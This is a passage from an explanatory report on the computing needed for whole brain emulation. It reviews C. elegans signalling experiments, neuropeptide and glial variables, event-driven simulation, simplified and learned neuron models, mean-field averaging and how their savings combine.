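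The most direct test of what a wiring diagram misses comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm with 302 neurons. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used 113 worms genetically modified to make two proteins, one that activates a neuron when light hits it and one that glows when calcium levels indicate activity. Every 30 seconds they activated a single neuron for a fraction of a second and recorded activity in the rest of the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. Activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity in 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent. Many of the remaining pairs passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence.

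Randi and colleagues then built a model from the wiring diagram, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to decide whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but across all pairs the model fit worse than predicting the average response for every pair. They next fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, allowing only connections found in the wiring diagram. This improved the fit, but it was still poor.

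The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of neuropeptides and modulators such as dopamine, to see whether signals outside the wiring explained what the wiring didn't predict. These worms had fewer functional connections, and the wiring predicted their signals somewhat better, though still poorly. In normal worms, some of the signals that depended on this release took effect in less than a second, often between neurons with no direct wired connection.

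Chemical signals outside synapses matter even on short timescales, but they probably explain only part of the mismatch. The rest could come from missing variables, simplifications in the neuron model or wrong values for ordinary parameters. The worms were also immobilised, and their genetic additions had made them less active than normal worms, so the measurements may not apply to a crawling worm.

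Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped where neuropeptide signals could travel. They combined a laboratory screen for matching peptides and receptors with data on which neurons make each one. Depending on how far peptides spread, their map connects 34 to 44 per cent of all possible pairs of neurons, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. Eighteen different peptide–receptor combinations link one pair of neuron types. Experiments would have to establish which of these possible routes carry signals that change behaviour.

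The worm C. elegans has more than 300 neuropeptides. Tracking each one's concentration at each neuron would take about 90,000 state variables, compared with only about 2,300 synaptic connections. That is an upper limit, since most neurons lack the receptors for most peptides. The worm has roughly 150 genes for peptide receptors, close to the human number, so chemical variety increases far less than brain size from worm to human. For a human brain, the number of variables depends mostly on how finely the model must track each chemical's location.

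### Glial cells

Glial cells support neurons and control the chemistry around them. They also produce slow calcium waves, respond to neuromodulators and release transmitters that excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that if this activity is significant and fine-grained, modelling it would raise storage at least tenfold. Processing would rise much less, because glial calcium changes over seconds. If neuronal variables were updated 10,000 times per second, adding ten glial variables for each one and updating them 10 times per second would increase the number of updates by 1 per cent.

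It is unknown whether an emulation needs to include glial cells. In the rat hippocampus, Bartol and colleagues found no relation between the size of a spine and its closeness to a glial cell, which is slight evidence against glia having a role in setting synaptic strength. They could not tell from still images whether glia affect the signals passing through those synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells among the features whose importance is poorly understood.

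### Electric fields and the space between cells

When a neuron fires, current flows through the fluid around it and can make neighbouring cells slightly more or less likely to fire, an effect called ephaptic transmission. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence for it in the olfactory system and in bundles of nerve fibres that have lost their insulation, along with a claim that it serves as communication in the hippocampus. Elsewhere, insulation and the fluid between cells should keep it weak. Everyday external fields also seem to have little effect on the nervous system. This evidence does not settle whether an emulation must model ephaptic transmission in any part of the brain.

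A model that includes them has to divide space itself into small cells. For a brain of 1.4 litres and cubes 10 micrometres wide, the count is

1.4 × 10⁻³ m³ ÷ (10⁻⁵ m)³ = 1.4 × 10^12 cubes

The roadmap gives this figure in its passage on electric fields, but its chapter on neural simulation gives 1.4 × 10^18 for cubes of the same size. The larger number would be right for cubes 0.1 micrometres wide. With the smaller, correct count, storing two field vectors and the local conductivity at one byte per component takes 12 bytes per cube, or about 17 terabytes in total. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the grid to need as much processing as a detailed compartment model of every neuron and glial cell. They give no calculation for this, and their model has about 700 times as many neuronal compartments as the grid has cubes.

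The same grid can track chemicals that drift between cells. At one byte per substance at each grid point, 200 signalling substances would take 280 terabytes, a small addition to the 10,000 terabytes of the compartment model. With the misprinted count, they would take 280 million terabytes.

Cubes of 10 micrometres are small enough for nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and can travel 100 to 200 micrometres. Simulations suggest that neighbouring cells can detect dopamine up to about 20 micrometres from its release, so the same cubes are rather coarse for it. If a substance needed cubes of 1 micrometre, the number of cubes would rise a thousandfold, and 200 such substances would take 28 times the memory of the compartment model. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose working out how far each known signalling substance travels, to find which ones need a grid at all.

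### Protein states and the argument that molecules matter

The number of possible state variables grows quickly when a model includes the molecules inside a cell. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in synaptic learning, and a database of human synapse proteins listed about 3,000 in 2008. Many proteins switch between forms when an enzyme attaches a phosphate group. A protein with ten independent attachment sites has 2^10, or 1,024, possible forms. If many of these forms had different effects, storing the state of each molecule could become simpler than counting the molecules in each form.

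The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) that models of the mind wrongly treat the brain as an electrical device. He argued that proteins inside neurons also perform computations, and that neuromodulators and hormones change how whole networks operate. Sandberg and Bostrom largely agree, and cite him to support their view that emulation needs more chemistry than most current models include. They note that chemical processes in neurons run on timescales from under a millisecond to weeks.

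Even if molecules matter, it is unclear how many variables are needed to describe their effect. In a 2006 review cited in the roadmap, Ajay and Bhalla suggested that much of the chemistry of learning may consist of redundant versions of a few functions, such as starting a change and maintaining it. If so, one variable per function might replace dozens of concentrations. Slow reactions also take little computing power to simulate. Gene activity changes over minutes to hours, so a model could update it far less often than a voltage.

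Both replies depend on facts that biologists have not yet established. Standard equations for chemical reactions assume that molecules mix freely, but membranes and anchoring proteins restrict their movement inside cells. Biologists also do not know whether a model can reproduce every lasting form of learning without tracking the genes involved. Thagard's argument is strongest for neuromodulators, where the worm experiments show fast effects that cannot be predicted from the wiring. The case for tracking the state of every protein is much weaker, because no experiment has shown that a circuit's behaviour depends on that much detail.

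### Scale separation and noise

The argument for simulating the brain only at a coarse level relies on scale separation. In some systems, fast or small events affect slower or larger ones only through a few summary quantities, so a model can leave out the rest. For example, a few equations for a laser's light can predict how the beam grows and fades without tracking each atom. A computer's logic also does not depend on the path of each electron. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting their large swirls requires simulating the small ones.

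Sandberg and Bostrom treat scale separation in the brain as an assumption that research still has to test. They suggest it might occur, for example, at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry, or between single molecules and concentrations. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable separation exists at any level. The best-supported separation is far below the levels they focus on. According to one estimate, quantum superpositions in neurons would last at most 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude less than the timescale of neural activity.

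Noise is another reason to think an emulation doesn't need state variables for every molecule. Synapses randomly fail to transmit signals, and chance collisions between a few molecules can determine whether a gene switches on. Because the brain works despite this noise, it cannot depend on the exact position of every molecule. A model could replace these random events with random numbers that have the same statistics.

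The same reasoning limits how precisely a model must store each variable. Each extra bit improves the ratio of signal to rounding error by about 6 decibels, or a factor of two. Electrical recordings from groups of neurons commonly show swings of millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of about 100, which 7 bits can represent.

Calculating a signal may require more precision than the signal itself. The example neuron earlier in this report changed by 0.70 millivolts in its first one-millisecond step, or about 0.07 millivolts in a step of 0.1 milliseconds. A one-byte variable covering a range of 100 millivolts has values 0.4 millivolts apart, so if the program rounded to the nearest value after each 0.1-millisecond step, the voltage would never change. Noise may therefore justify storing synaptic strengths in 8 bits, but not voltages.

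Small events can also have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that stimulating one neuron can influence a sensory decision. The noise argument still holds, because a brain also diverges from its own earlier behaviour when chance events differ. But because small events can matter, the model's random numbers must have the right size and timing. For instance, if calcium levels change how often a synapse fails, the model needs a variable for calcium even though each failure is random.

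In some cold-water drownings, brain activity has stopped and later returned with the person's identity intact. This suggests that an emulation might not need to copy the exact voltages and calcium levels at the moment of the scan, though it would still need both as state variables.

### The worm as a test

In *C. elegans*, the difficulty of knowing what to compute can be separated from the difficulty of computing it. Simulating its 302 neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, at 1,200 operations per neuron per millisecond, takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Dividing each neuron into 1,000 compartments would raise this to 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which a single modern graphics processor can exceed. Tracking 90,000 peptide concentrations as well would add little.

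Researchers have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but they have tried and failed for more than 25 years to build a faithful emulation, according to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University released a model that responded to a poke on the head, but they had used machine learning to choose parameters that produced this response, because nobody had measured the real ones. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in about 2011, also stalled for lack of data. David Dalrymple, who led a parallel effort, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020.

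The essay attributes this to missing measurements. Electron microscopy of dead tissue shows where neurons connect, but not how strongly a synapse acts or when a neuron responds. Measuring electrical properties traditionally requires an electrode on each cell, and a skilled researcher can manage about three cells at once. The 1986 diagram also combined parts of five different worms. Zanichelli and colleagues say the same of brain models in general. They add that many different sets of parameters often fit the same passive recordings, so researchers also need to stimulate neurons and record the effects.

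Some narrower models have succeeded, though they are still far from reproducing the whole worm. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the worm's wiring, with simulated bodies, now reproduce specific behaviours. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core set of neurons that control crawling and compares their simulated responses with the measurements by Randi and colleagues. Without any stimulus, the model's forward-crawling neurons settle at higher activity than its reversing neurons, a bias towards forward movement that an earlier study also found.

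The worm therefore shows that ample computing power does not make up for missing data, but it provides little evidence about how much computing power a human brain needs. When a model with guessed parameters fails, it is unclear whether it had too little detail, because the right parameters might have made it work. The failure also does not show that a human emulation would need little computing power once the data existed. Worm neurons mostly signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, and a complete worm emulation might still need many more variables per neuron than current models have.

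### What the 2007 workshop expected

In the workshop's poll, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6 of the roadmap's scheme, which range from spiking neurons to cell metabolism. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes (levels 8 and 9), but that most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5.

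John Fiala, who proposed the scheme of levels, argued that capturing what makes one brain different from another requires at least level 4. He thought level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture the full contribution of ion channels, internal chemical signals and random transmitter release. Other participants put the minimum for individual differences at level 5.

The poll records what a small group thought before most of the experiments described here. The roadmap thanks only 13 participants by name, and they included the economist Robin Hanson as well as specialists in brain scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom also published informal judgements of whether an emulation would need particular features:

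| Feature | Needed for emulation? | Difficulty if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term synaptic change | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered transmitters and modulators | Very likely | Minor |
| Undiscovered ion channels | Very likely | Minor |
| Chemicals spreading between cells | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| New neurons and rewiring | Somewhat likely | Medium |
| Glial cells | Possible | Minor |
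| Electric fields outside cells | Possible | Medium |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | Profound |

The worm results support the high rating for modulators and strengthen the case for including chemicals that spread between cells. They also suggest that "minor" understates the difficulty. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call building quantitative models of these interactions a sizeable challenge.

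### How to show that a variable can be dropped

Sandberg and Bostrom propose starting from a "gold standard" model that is as detailed as possible. Researchers would then simplify it step by step until its larger-scale behaviour changed noticeably. To test a neuropeptide, for example, they could run the full model many times with different random noise, then repeat the runs with the peptide's concentration fixed at its average. If the two sets of runs differed no more than runs within the first set, the model could treat that concentration as a parameter. The next experiment would fix several variables together, since two chemicals might each compensate for the loss of the other.

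The full model has to match a real animal first, or the test shows only what matters inside the model. It also needs more computing power than the simplified model it is meant to justify, so small animals are the practical place to start. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, and collecting detailed data on structure, molecules and activity from each individual animal. Researchers could then remove a mechanism from the animal, as Randi and colleagues did in living worms with their mutation, remove the same mechanism from the model, and check whether the same signals disappear in both.

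The results would apply only to the conditions tested. A modulator that stays constant in a resting animal may change during hunger, sleep or learning, and a variable with no effect over an hour may influence which memories last a month. Refitting the simplified model could also hide a loss of accuracy, because other parameters would compensate for the missing variable's average effect. The comparison therefore has to include conditions not used to fit the model.

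## Experiments with cheaper ways to update the model

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that algorithmic shortcuts might bring "drastic improvements" in the amount of computing needed to update a brain model. Some shortcuts are exact because they skip only arithmetic that would not change the result. Others are approximations that replace the equations inside each neuron but are meant to keep its spikes the same. Functional replacements keep only what a circuit does, such as finding edges in an image, without modelling its neurons.

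A model that uses exact shortcuts is still an emulation because it follows the same internal rule. A model that approximates each neuron is also an emulation if spiking neurons are a fine enough level of detail and the errors stay below the brain's own noise, but it no longer emulates the inside of the cell. A functional replacement is only a simulation in the strict sense. A model that averages over groups of neurons can at most emulate the groups.

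### Updating only when a spike arrives

In 2007 Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, compared two ways to advance a network. A clock-driven program updates every neuron at every time step. An event-driven program keeps a queue of coming spikes, jumps to the next one, and updates only the neurons that send or receive it. The clock-driven cost is the sum of neuron updates and spike deliveries given earlier. For the event-driven cost of one second of biological time, Sandberg and Bostrom use another formula from the same review:

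(c_U + c_S + c_Q) × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, p the number of synapses per neuron and F the firing rate. Updating a neuron once takes c_U of computation. The program must also work out when the neuron will next fire, which takes c_S, and keep the queue in order, which takes c_Q. A clock-driven program skips those two steps but needs c_P of computation to deliver each spike.

The largest reduction is at the synapses, where updates fall a thousandfold, from 10^18 per second to 10^15, if neurons fire once per second on average. Both formulas already include this reduction, since even a clock-driven program can deliver spikes only when they occur. Sandberg and Bostrom's processing total for spiking neurons does not include it, because they count an update for every connection at every time step.

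Event-driven updating saves much less computation on the neurons themselves. A neuron with 10,000 synapses receives about 10,000 spikes per second, so an event-driven program updates it every 0.1 milliseconds on average, as often as a clock-driven program with 0.1-millisecond steps. With those steps, the event-driven program needs less computation only if c_S + c_Q is less than c_P, which is unlikely because delivering a spike takes little more than an addition. With 1-millisecond steps, the clock-driven program needs a tenth as many neuron updates.

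Benchmarks fit this analysis. In tests without learning, the event-driven simulator described in *EvtSNN* was the fastest for networks of a few hundred neurons, but a version of the clock-driven simulator Brian2 with 1-millisecond steps was faster for larger ones. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* found that event-driven updating was faster than ordinary time-stepping and scaled better as neurons were added. The speedup comes from less work on synapses, because the method mainly avoids updating the synaptic currents of neurons that have not spiked.

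A second exact shortcut merges synapses. Suppose that each synapse i adds a conductance g_i to the receiving cell, which jumps by w_i when a spike arrives and then decays:

τ · dg_i/dt = −g_i

If all the synapses decay at the same rate, their total conductance, g, obeys the same equation as each individual conductance. The cell's voltage depends only on g, so the program can replace 10,000 changing variables with one and add w_i to it when a spike arrives at synapse i. It still has to store every w_i. Brette and colleagues point out that this method fails when the effect of a spike depends on the synapse's current state. The method therefore can't be used for synapses that saturate or for those with NMDA receptors, whose response is not linear.

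The branching shape of neurons allows another reduction in computation without approximation. Solving 10,000 linked voltage equations by a general method could take around 10^12 operations per step. Because dendrites branch like trees, a program can instead solve the equations by working inwards from the tips. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) describes methods for a large class of branched neuron models that need operations only in proportion to the number of compartments. The roadmap's estimates assume a fixed amount of computation per compartment, so they already include this saving.

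### When the model changes between spikes

The thousandfold saving requires that nothing has to happen at a synapse until the next spike. This does not mean that the synapse must stay constant. If a synapse weakens with use and then recovers exponentially, a formula gives its state after any delay:

x(t + Δ) = x_rest + (x(t) − x_rest) · e^(−Δ/τ)

The program can apply this formula when the next spike arrives, which takes a few operations instead of hundreds of steps. Brette and colleagues cite work that adapts short-term depression and some forms of spike-timing-dependent learning to such updates. If learning also changes a synapse when the receiving neuron fires, the program must update synapses roughly twice as often, and the saving falls from a factor of 1,000 to about 500.

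The saving shrinks further if no formula exists, for example because the synapse responds to a constantly changing voltage or calcium level. If the program has to follow the effect of each spike in 1-millisecond steps for a tenth of a second, then at one spike per second each synapse needs 100 updates instead of one, and the saving falls to tenfold. If 1 per cent of synapses need updates at every step and the rest need one per spike, the total is about 1.1 × 10^16 updates per second and the saving is 91-fold. There is no saving if all synapses need updates at every step. Even when a formula exists, a higher firing rate reduces the saving, to a hundredfold at 10 spikes per second.

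Gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons, cause a different problem. Current flows through them whenever the two neurons' voltages differ, so the program has to calculate it at every time step, not only when a neuron spikes. If each of 10^11 neurons had ten gap junctions and the model took 10,000 steps per second, calculating the currents would take at least 10^16 operations per second, ten times the number of spike deliveries at 1 hertz. Ten gap junctions per neuron is only an illustration, but a small number of continuous connections can require more computation than thousands of ordinary synapses. Brette and colleagues left such connections out of their analysis and warned that including them could greatly increase the minimum number of operations.

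Event-driven updating also needs a formula for the neuron itself. The leaky integrate-and-fire model has one, and by 2007 researchers had extended the method to some models with more realistic synapses. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no such formula. *FNS allows efficient event-driven spiking neural network simulations* describes a simulator built around a modified integrate-and-fire neuron, which can respond to input with a delay and still allows event-driven updates. One compromise for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons is to give each its own time step, which shortens as the neuron's voltage nears the threshold. This is an approximation, and the amount of computation it saves depends on how often neurons are close to firing.

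### Small errors in spike timing

The main advantage of event-driven updating may be accuracy. A simple clock-driven program moves each spike to the nearest time step, so two spikes that arrive one after the other can end up simultaneous. Brette and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the same models with different time steps and comparing them with an event-driven version.

For a single neuron with fixed synapses, the errors shifted, removed or added some spikes but left the long-run firing statistics unchanged. In a network of 225 neurons, all connected to one another, small timing errors could delay, cancel or create moments when most of the neurons fired together.

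Errors built up when the model included learning. The researchers simulated one neuron with 1,000 synapses that strengthened or weakened depending on the order of spikes. Over 1,000 seconds, the version with 0.1-millisecond steps fired about 10 per cent more often than the event-driven version. The two agreed closely only when the steps were a hundred times shorter. Individual synapses could also strengthen in one version and weaken in the other.

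The coarse time step consistently raised the firing rate, so its error can't be treated as equivalent to the brain's own noise, which shifts spikes both earlier and later. Shortening every step a hundredfold would require a hundred times as many neuron updates. A solution that needs less computation is to keep the 0.1-millisecond steps but store the exact time of each spike within them. This works as long as the step is shorter than the shortest delay between neurons, because then no neuron can affect another within the same step.

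### Simpler equations for each neuron

Izhikevich (2004) ranked neuron models by how many kinds of firing behaviour they can produce and how many operations they need. Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce his results, which exclude synapses and dendrites:

| Model | Biological features | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 5 | 10 |
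| Izhikevich | 21 | 13 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 11 | 72 |
| Hindmarsh–Rose | 18 | 120 |
| Wilson | 15 | 180 |
| Morris–Lecar | 14 | 600 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 19 | 1,200 |

Izhikevich derived his model by simplifying the Hodgkin–Huxley equations while preserving the geometry of how the cell moves between resting and firing. His model takes about 1/92 as much computation as Hodgkin–Huxley. Of the models in the table, only Morris–Lecar and Hodgkin–Huxley are meant to represent the cell's biophysics, while the others are meant only to reproduce the pattern of spikes.

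The ranking shows whether a model can produce a behaviour, such as firing in bursts, with suitable parameters. It does not measure how well the model predicts a particular cell's spikes, which an emulation must do. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, whether such a shortcut is acceptable depends on how much the cell's internal biophysics affects properties that matter to the network, such as exact spike timing.

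The saving in computation is also in doubt. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models* (2014), Skocik and Long solved the integrate-and-fire, Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models with three numerical methods and found how short the time step had to be for accurate results. They concluded that the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models need comparable amounts of computation and that only leaky integrate-and-fire clearly needs less.

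The disagreement shows how much the amount of computation depends on the time step. A model that takes 13 operations per step needs 13 operations per millisecond with 1-millisecond steps, but 1,300 with 0.01-millisecond steps. In *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, Valadez Godinez, Sossa Azuela and Santiago Montero note that computation rises as a power law as the step shrinks, and that both computation and accuracy depend on how the model generates its spikes. Skocik and Long compared the models only during regular spiking, so other firing patterns might give a different ratio. Their comparison is still the better guide for an emulation, because they required the models to meet a standard of accuracy.

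Simplifying the dendrites could save more computation than simplifying the spike equations. Each compartment takes about as much computation as one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, so a neuron with 10,000 compartments takes about 10,000 times as much. An appendix to the roadmap gives the total for 10^15 compartments as 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but the correct figure is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, because the 1,200 operations it counts per compartment cover only a millisecond.

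One way to avoid this computation is to treat each dendritic branch as a unit that adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Collins describes a 2018 model of this kind by Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues, who fitted it to data from a highly detailed compartment model. The simpler model's activity closely resembled that of the detailed one.

### Learned substitutes for a detailed neuron

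Researchers can also train a neural network to replace a detailed neuron model. They run the detailed model on many patterns of input spikes, record its output, and train the network to reproduce it. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London did this for a model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large branching neuron in the cortex. Their network needed about 10 million parameters to predict the spikes accurately to the millisecond.

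In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) suspected that the network was so large because its design was poorly suited to modelling neurons. It was a temporal convolutional network, which calculates each output from a window of past inputs. Their model, the ELM neuron, keeps a memory that it updates at each step.

Each synapse in the ELM neuron has a trace that jumps when a spike arrives and then fades. A small neural network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the cell's current memory and proposes a change Δm for each memory unit. The unit then updates its value m:

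new m = κ · m + λ(1 − κ) · Δm,  κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

The value of a unit with a large τ decays slowly, and λ controls how strongly new input affects it. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the cell's voltage and its chance of firing. A smaller version, called Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses on each of 45 branches and passes only the 45 sums to the network.

Spieler and colleagues tested the models on the same simulated pyramidal cell, which had 1,278 input channels. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher chance of firing to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed an AUC of 0.991 as good enough.

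| Model | Trained parameters | Million operations per sample | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | not given | 0.912 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | 266 | 0.991 |
| ELM, 20 memory units | 53,000 | 55 | 0.992 |
| Branch-ELM, 20 memory units | 8,100 | 18 | 0.992 |

Both ELM versions predicted spikes accurately with 10 to 20 memory units, compared with the one or two state variables in most simple neuron models. Removing the hidden layer sharply reduced accuracy, so the cell's inputs interact nonlinearly. But summing the inputs within each branch reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that most of the interaction is between branches.

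Because spikes are rare, a substitute with an AUC of 0.992 can still produce many false ones. A neuron firing once per second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a substitute that fired wrongly in 0.1 per cent of those milliseconds would roughly double the firing rate.

The computing required also falls by less than the number of parameters. The operation counts match samples of 500 milliseconds, so a Branch-ELM needs about 37 million FLOP/s, as much as 30 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments. This is about 1/330 of what the roadmap's neuron with 10,000 compartments needs and 1/16 of what one with 500 needs. But it is roughly nine times what a five-compartment neuron and its synapses need in the 2025 estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues.

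Spieler and colleagues fitted their model to a simulated cell of one type, so any errors in that simulation carry over to the model. The model's memory units had timescales of up to 150 milliseconds, too short for slow chemical changes. The researchers did not test whether the model still matches the simulated cell after that cell's synapses change, as happens during learning. The model's parameters also have no direct biological meaning, so it is unclear which one to adjust to represent, for example, more dopamine.

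Training is another obstacle. Most of Spieler and colleagues' training runs took less than 24 hours on a single GPU. Even at one hour per cell, training a separate substitute for each of 86 billion neurons would take about 10 million GPU-years. A project would instead have to train one network per cell type and set the differences between individual cells directly from the brain scan, which Spieler and colleagues did not attempt.

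### Averages over populations

Mean-field models save far more computation by replacing thousands of neurons with a few averages, such as the firing rate of the excitatory cells in a region. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) reviews these models and examines which biological mechanisms they still capture after averaging.

Models of neuronal populations differ in the detail they keep. The oldest, by Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan, describes excitatory and inhibitory groups with response curves that the modeller chooses, so its parameters correspond only loosely to properties of cells. Wong–Wang models keep one slow synaptic process and assume that all faster processes adjust instantly. Population-density models keep the full distribution of neuronal states, but become computationally demanding as each neuron gains more variables. Master-equation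 models describe the probability of different levels of activity and can include the random fluctuations of a finite group.

Bossard and colleagues show that some mean-field models can account for the speed of excitatory and inhibitory synapses and for how neurons become less responsive after firing. This makes the models useful for studying how an anaesthetic changes activity across the brain. But they rest on strong assumptions, including that the neurons in each group are similar and that their recent history matters only through a few variables. The first-order versions used for whole brains also leave out how activity in different groups fluctuates together.

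Even "exact" reductions are exact only for an idealised network. One, by Ernest Montbrió, Diego Pazó and Alex Roxin, reduces a network to two equations without error. It applies to infinitely many simple neurons, each coupled to all the others, whose excitabilities follow one particular statistical distribution, and no brain meets these conditions.

The main drawback of mean-field models for emulation is that they do not distinguish individual neurons. If 100 neurons in a group of 1,000 are active, there are more than 10^139 possible sets of active cells, but a model that tracks only the average represents them all as the same state. It also replaces individual synapses with average connection strengths, so two people with different memories but the same averages would have identical models. Mean-field models could serve as emulations only if these differences did not matter, which is hard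 to reconcile with the evidence that learning changes particular synapses.

Mean-field models do not always need much less computing power than models of individual neurons. Bossard and colleagues note that a small network of integrate-and-fire neurons can take about as much computing power as an elaborate mean-field model of the same region. If a model tracks how every pair of regions varies together, its number of variables also grows with the square of the number of regions.

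### Matching abilities instead of mechanisms

Some widely cited estimates are of the computing power a program would need to do what the brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina because engineers had already written programs for similar tasks, such as detecting edges and motion. He estimated that matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second, with the image processed ten times per second. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

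The method assumes that the rest of the brain needs as much computing for its size as the retina does, and that the image-processing programs do everything the retina does. Different choices change the answer considerably. Sandberg and Bostrom list another retina-based estimate, by Ralph Merkle, of 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. The ratio of instructions to floating-point operations also varies at least a hundredfold between computers in the roadmap's data.

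Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, compared several estimation methods. He considered it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. His estimate covers the computing power needed to run such software, which nobody knew how to write. Shiller (2026) points out in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that counting operations is informative only with some sense of what different totals mean.

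Matching the brain's abilities is a different goal from emulating a brain. A program could recognise faces as well as a particular person without recognising that person's friends. It could also use a different method from the brain's, and so need far fewer or far more operations. Carlsmith's estimate therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on the computing power an emulation needs.

Functional replacements also give up one of the main attractions of emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a project could copy a brain from detailed data about its parts and local rules, without understanding how the whole system works. But researchers have to know what a circuit does before they can replace it with a program that does the same job. They know this fairly well for parts of the retina, but not for most of the cortex.

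A mixed model might still use some functional replacements. Sandberg and Bostrom allow different levels of detail in different parts of the brain, and compare this to software emulators that hand a mathematical calculation to the host computer's processor. A program could replace the retina with little risk to memories or personality. The saving is limited by the replaced part's share of the computing, so replacing a part that takes a tenth of it cannot speed up the whole model by more than about 11 per cent.

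### Which savings multiply

Multiplying individual savings together often gives the wrong answer. Event-driven delivery reduces the computation for synapses by a factor of 1,000, and on Izhikevich's figures his model reduces the computation for neurons by a factor of 92. These savings apply to different parts of the computation, so the totals for synapses and neurons have to be added, rather than the savings multiplied to give 92,000. The following table does this for 10^11 single-compartment neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing once per second, with one operation per synaptic update.

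| Neuron model | Synapses updated | Neurons (FLOP/s) | Synapses (FLOP/s) | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin–Huxley | every millisecond | 1.2 × 10^17 | 10^18 | none |
| Izhikevich | every millisecond | 1.3 × 10^15 | 10^18 | 1.1-fold |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | at each spike | 1.2 × 10^17 | 10^15 | 9-fold |
| Izhikevich | at each spike | 1.3 × 10^15 | 10^15 | 490-fold |

Simplifying the neurons saves almost no computation while the synapses account for most of it. As the synapses are made to need less computation, the neurons soon account for most of what remains. The combined saving falls from 490-fold to 9-fold if Skocik and Long are right that an accurate Izhikevich model needs about as much computation as Hodgkin–Huxley. Integrate-and-fire neurons would still need only 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but they fitted the detailed pyramidal cell poorly.

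Other reductions in computation overlap because they replace the same part of the model. A project that replaces a group of neurons with ELM models cannot also reduce computation by averaging over that group. It also cannot count a longer time step as a further reduction, because the estimate of the ELM's computing needs already assumes 1-millisecond steps.

Combining some methods multiplies their savings. A Branch-ELM has 4,500 synaptic traces, which account for about four-fifths of its operations. If all the traces on a branch fade at the same rate, the exact merging method can replace them with one trace per branch. By a rough count, this would reduce the computation from 37 million to about 7 million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1,700 times less than the 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for full compartment models.

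Storage falls much less than computation. At four bytes per parameter, a Branch-ELM takes 32 kilobytes, compared with 100 kilobytes for the roadmap's neuron with 10,000 compartments. The synaptic strengths must still be stored after the traces are merged. The model would need about 220 FLOP/s per byte, below the 320 that the supercomputer El Capitan provides. If substitutes of this kind worked throughout the brain, memory would become the tighter limit even for neurons with realistic dendrites. Regenerating synapses whenever they are needed, instead of storing them, would reduce the memory required, but only for networks that do not copy a particular brain.

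### From one neuron to a network

These savings are useful only if a substitute that is accurate on its own stays accurate among billions of others. Random errors partly cancel out. If a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs with independent errors, the error in the average is a hundredth of the typical error in one input. Errors that all point the same way do not cancel, and a network can amplify them. If each extra spike causes 0.9 further spikes on average, a bias that initially adds 1 per cent to the firing rate eventually adds

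1% ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10%

Real brains have ways of keeping activity stable, and a model that includes them might correct such a bias. But the correction might change synapses that should have stayed the same. The experiments by Brette and colleagues give reason for concern, because their versions differed only in how precisely they recorded time, yet learning made them diverge.

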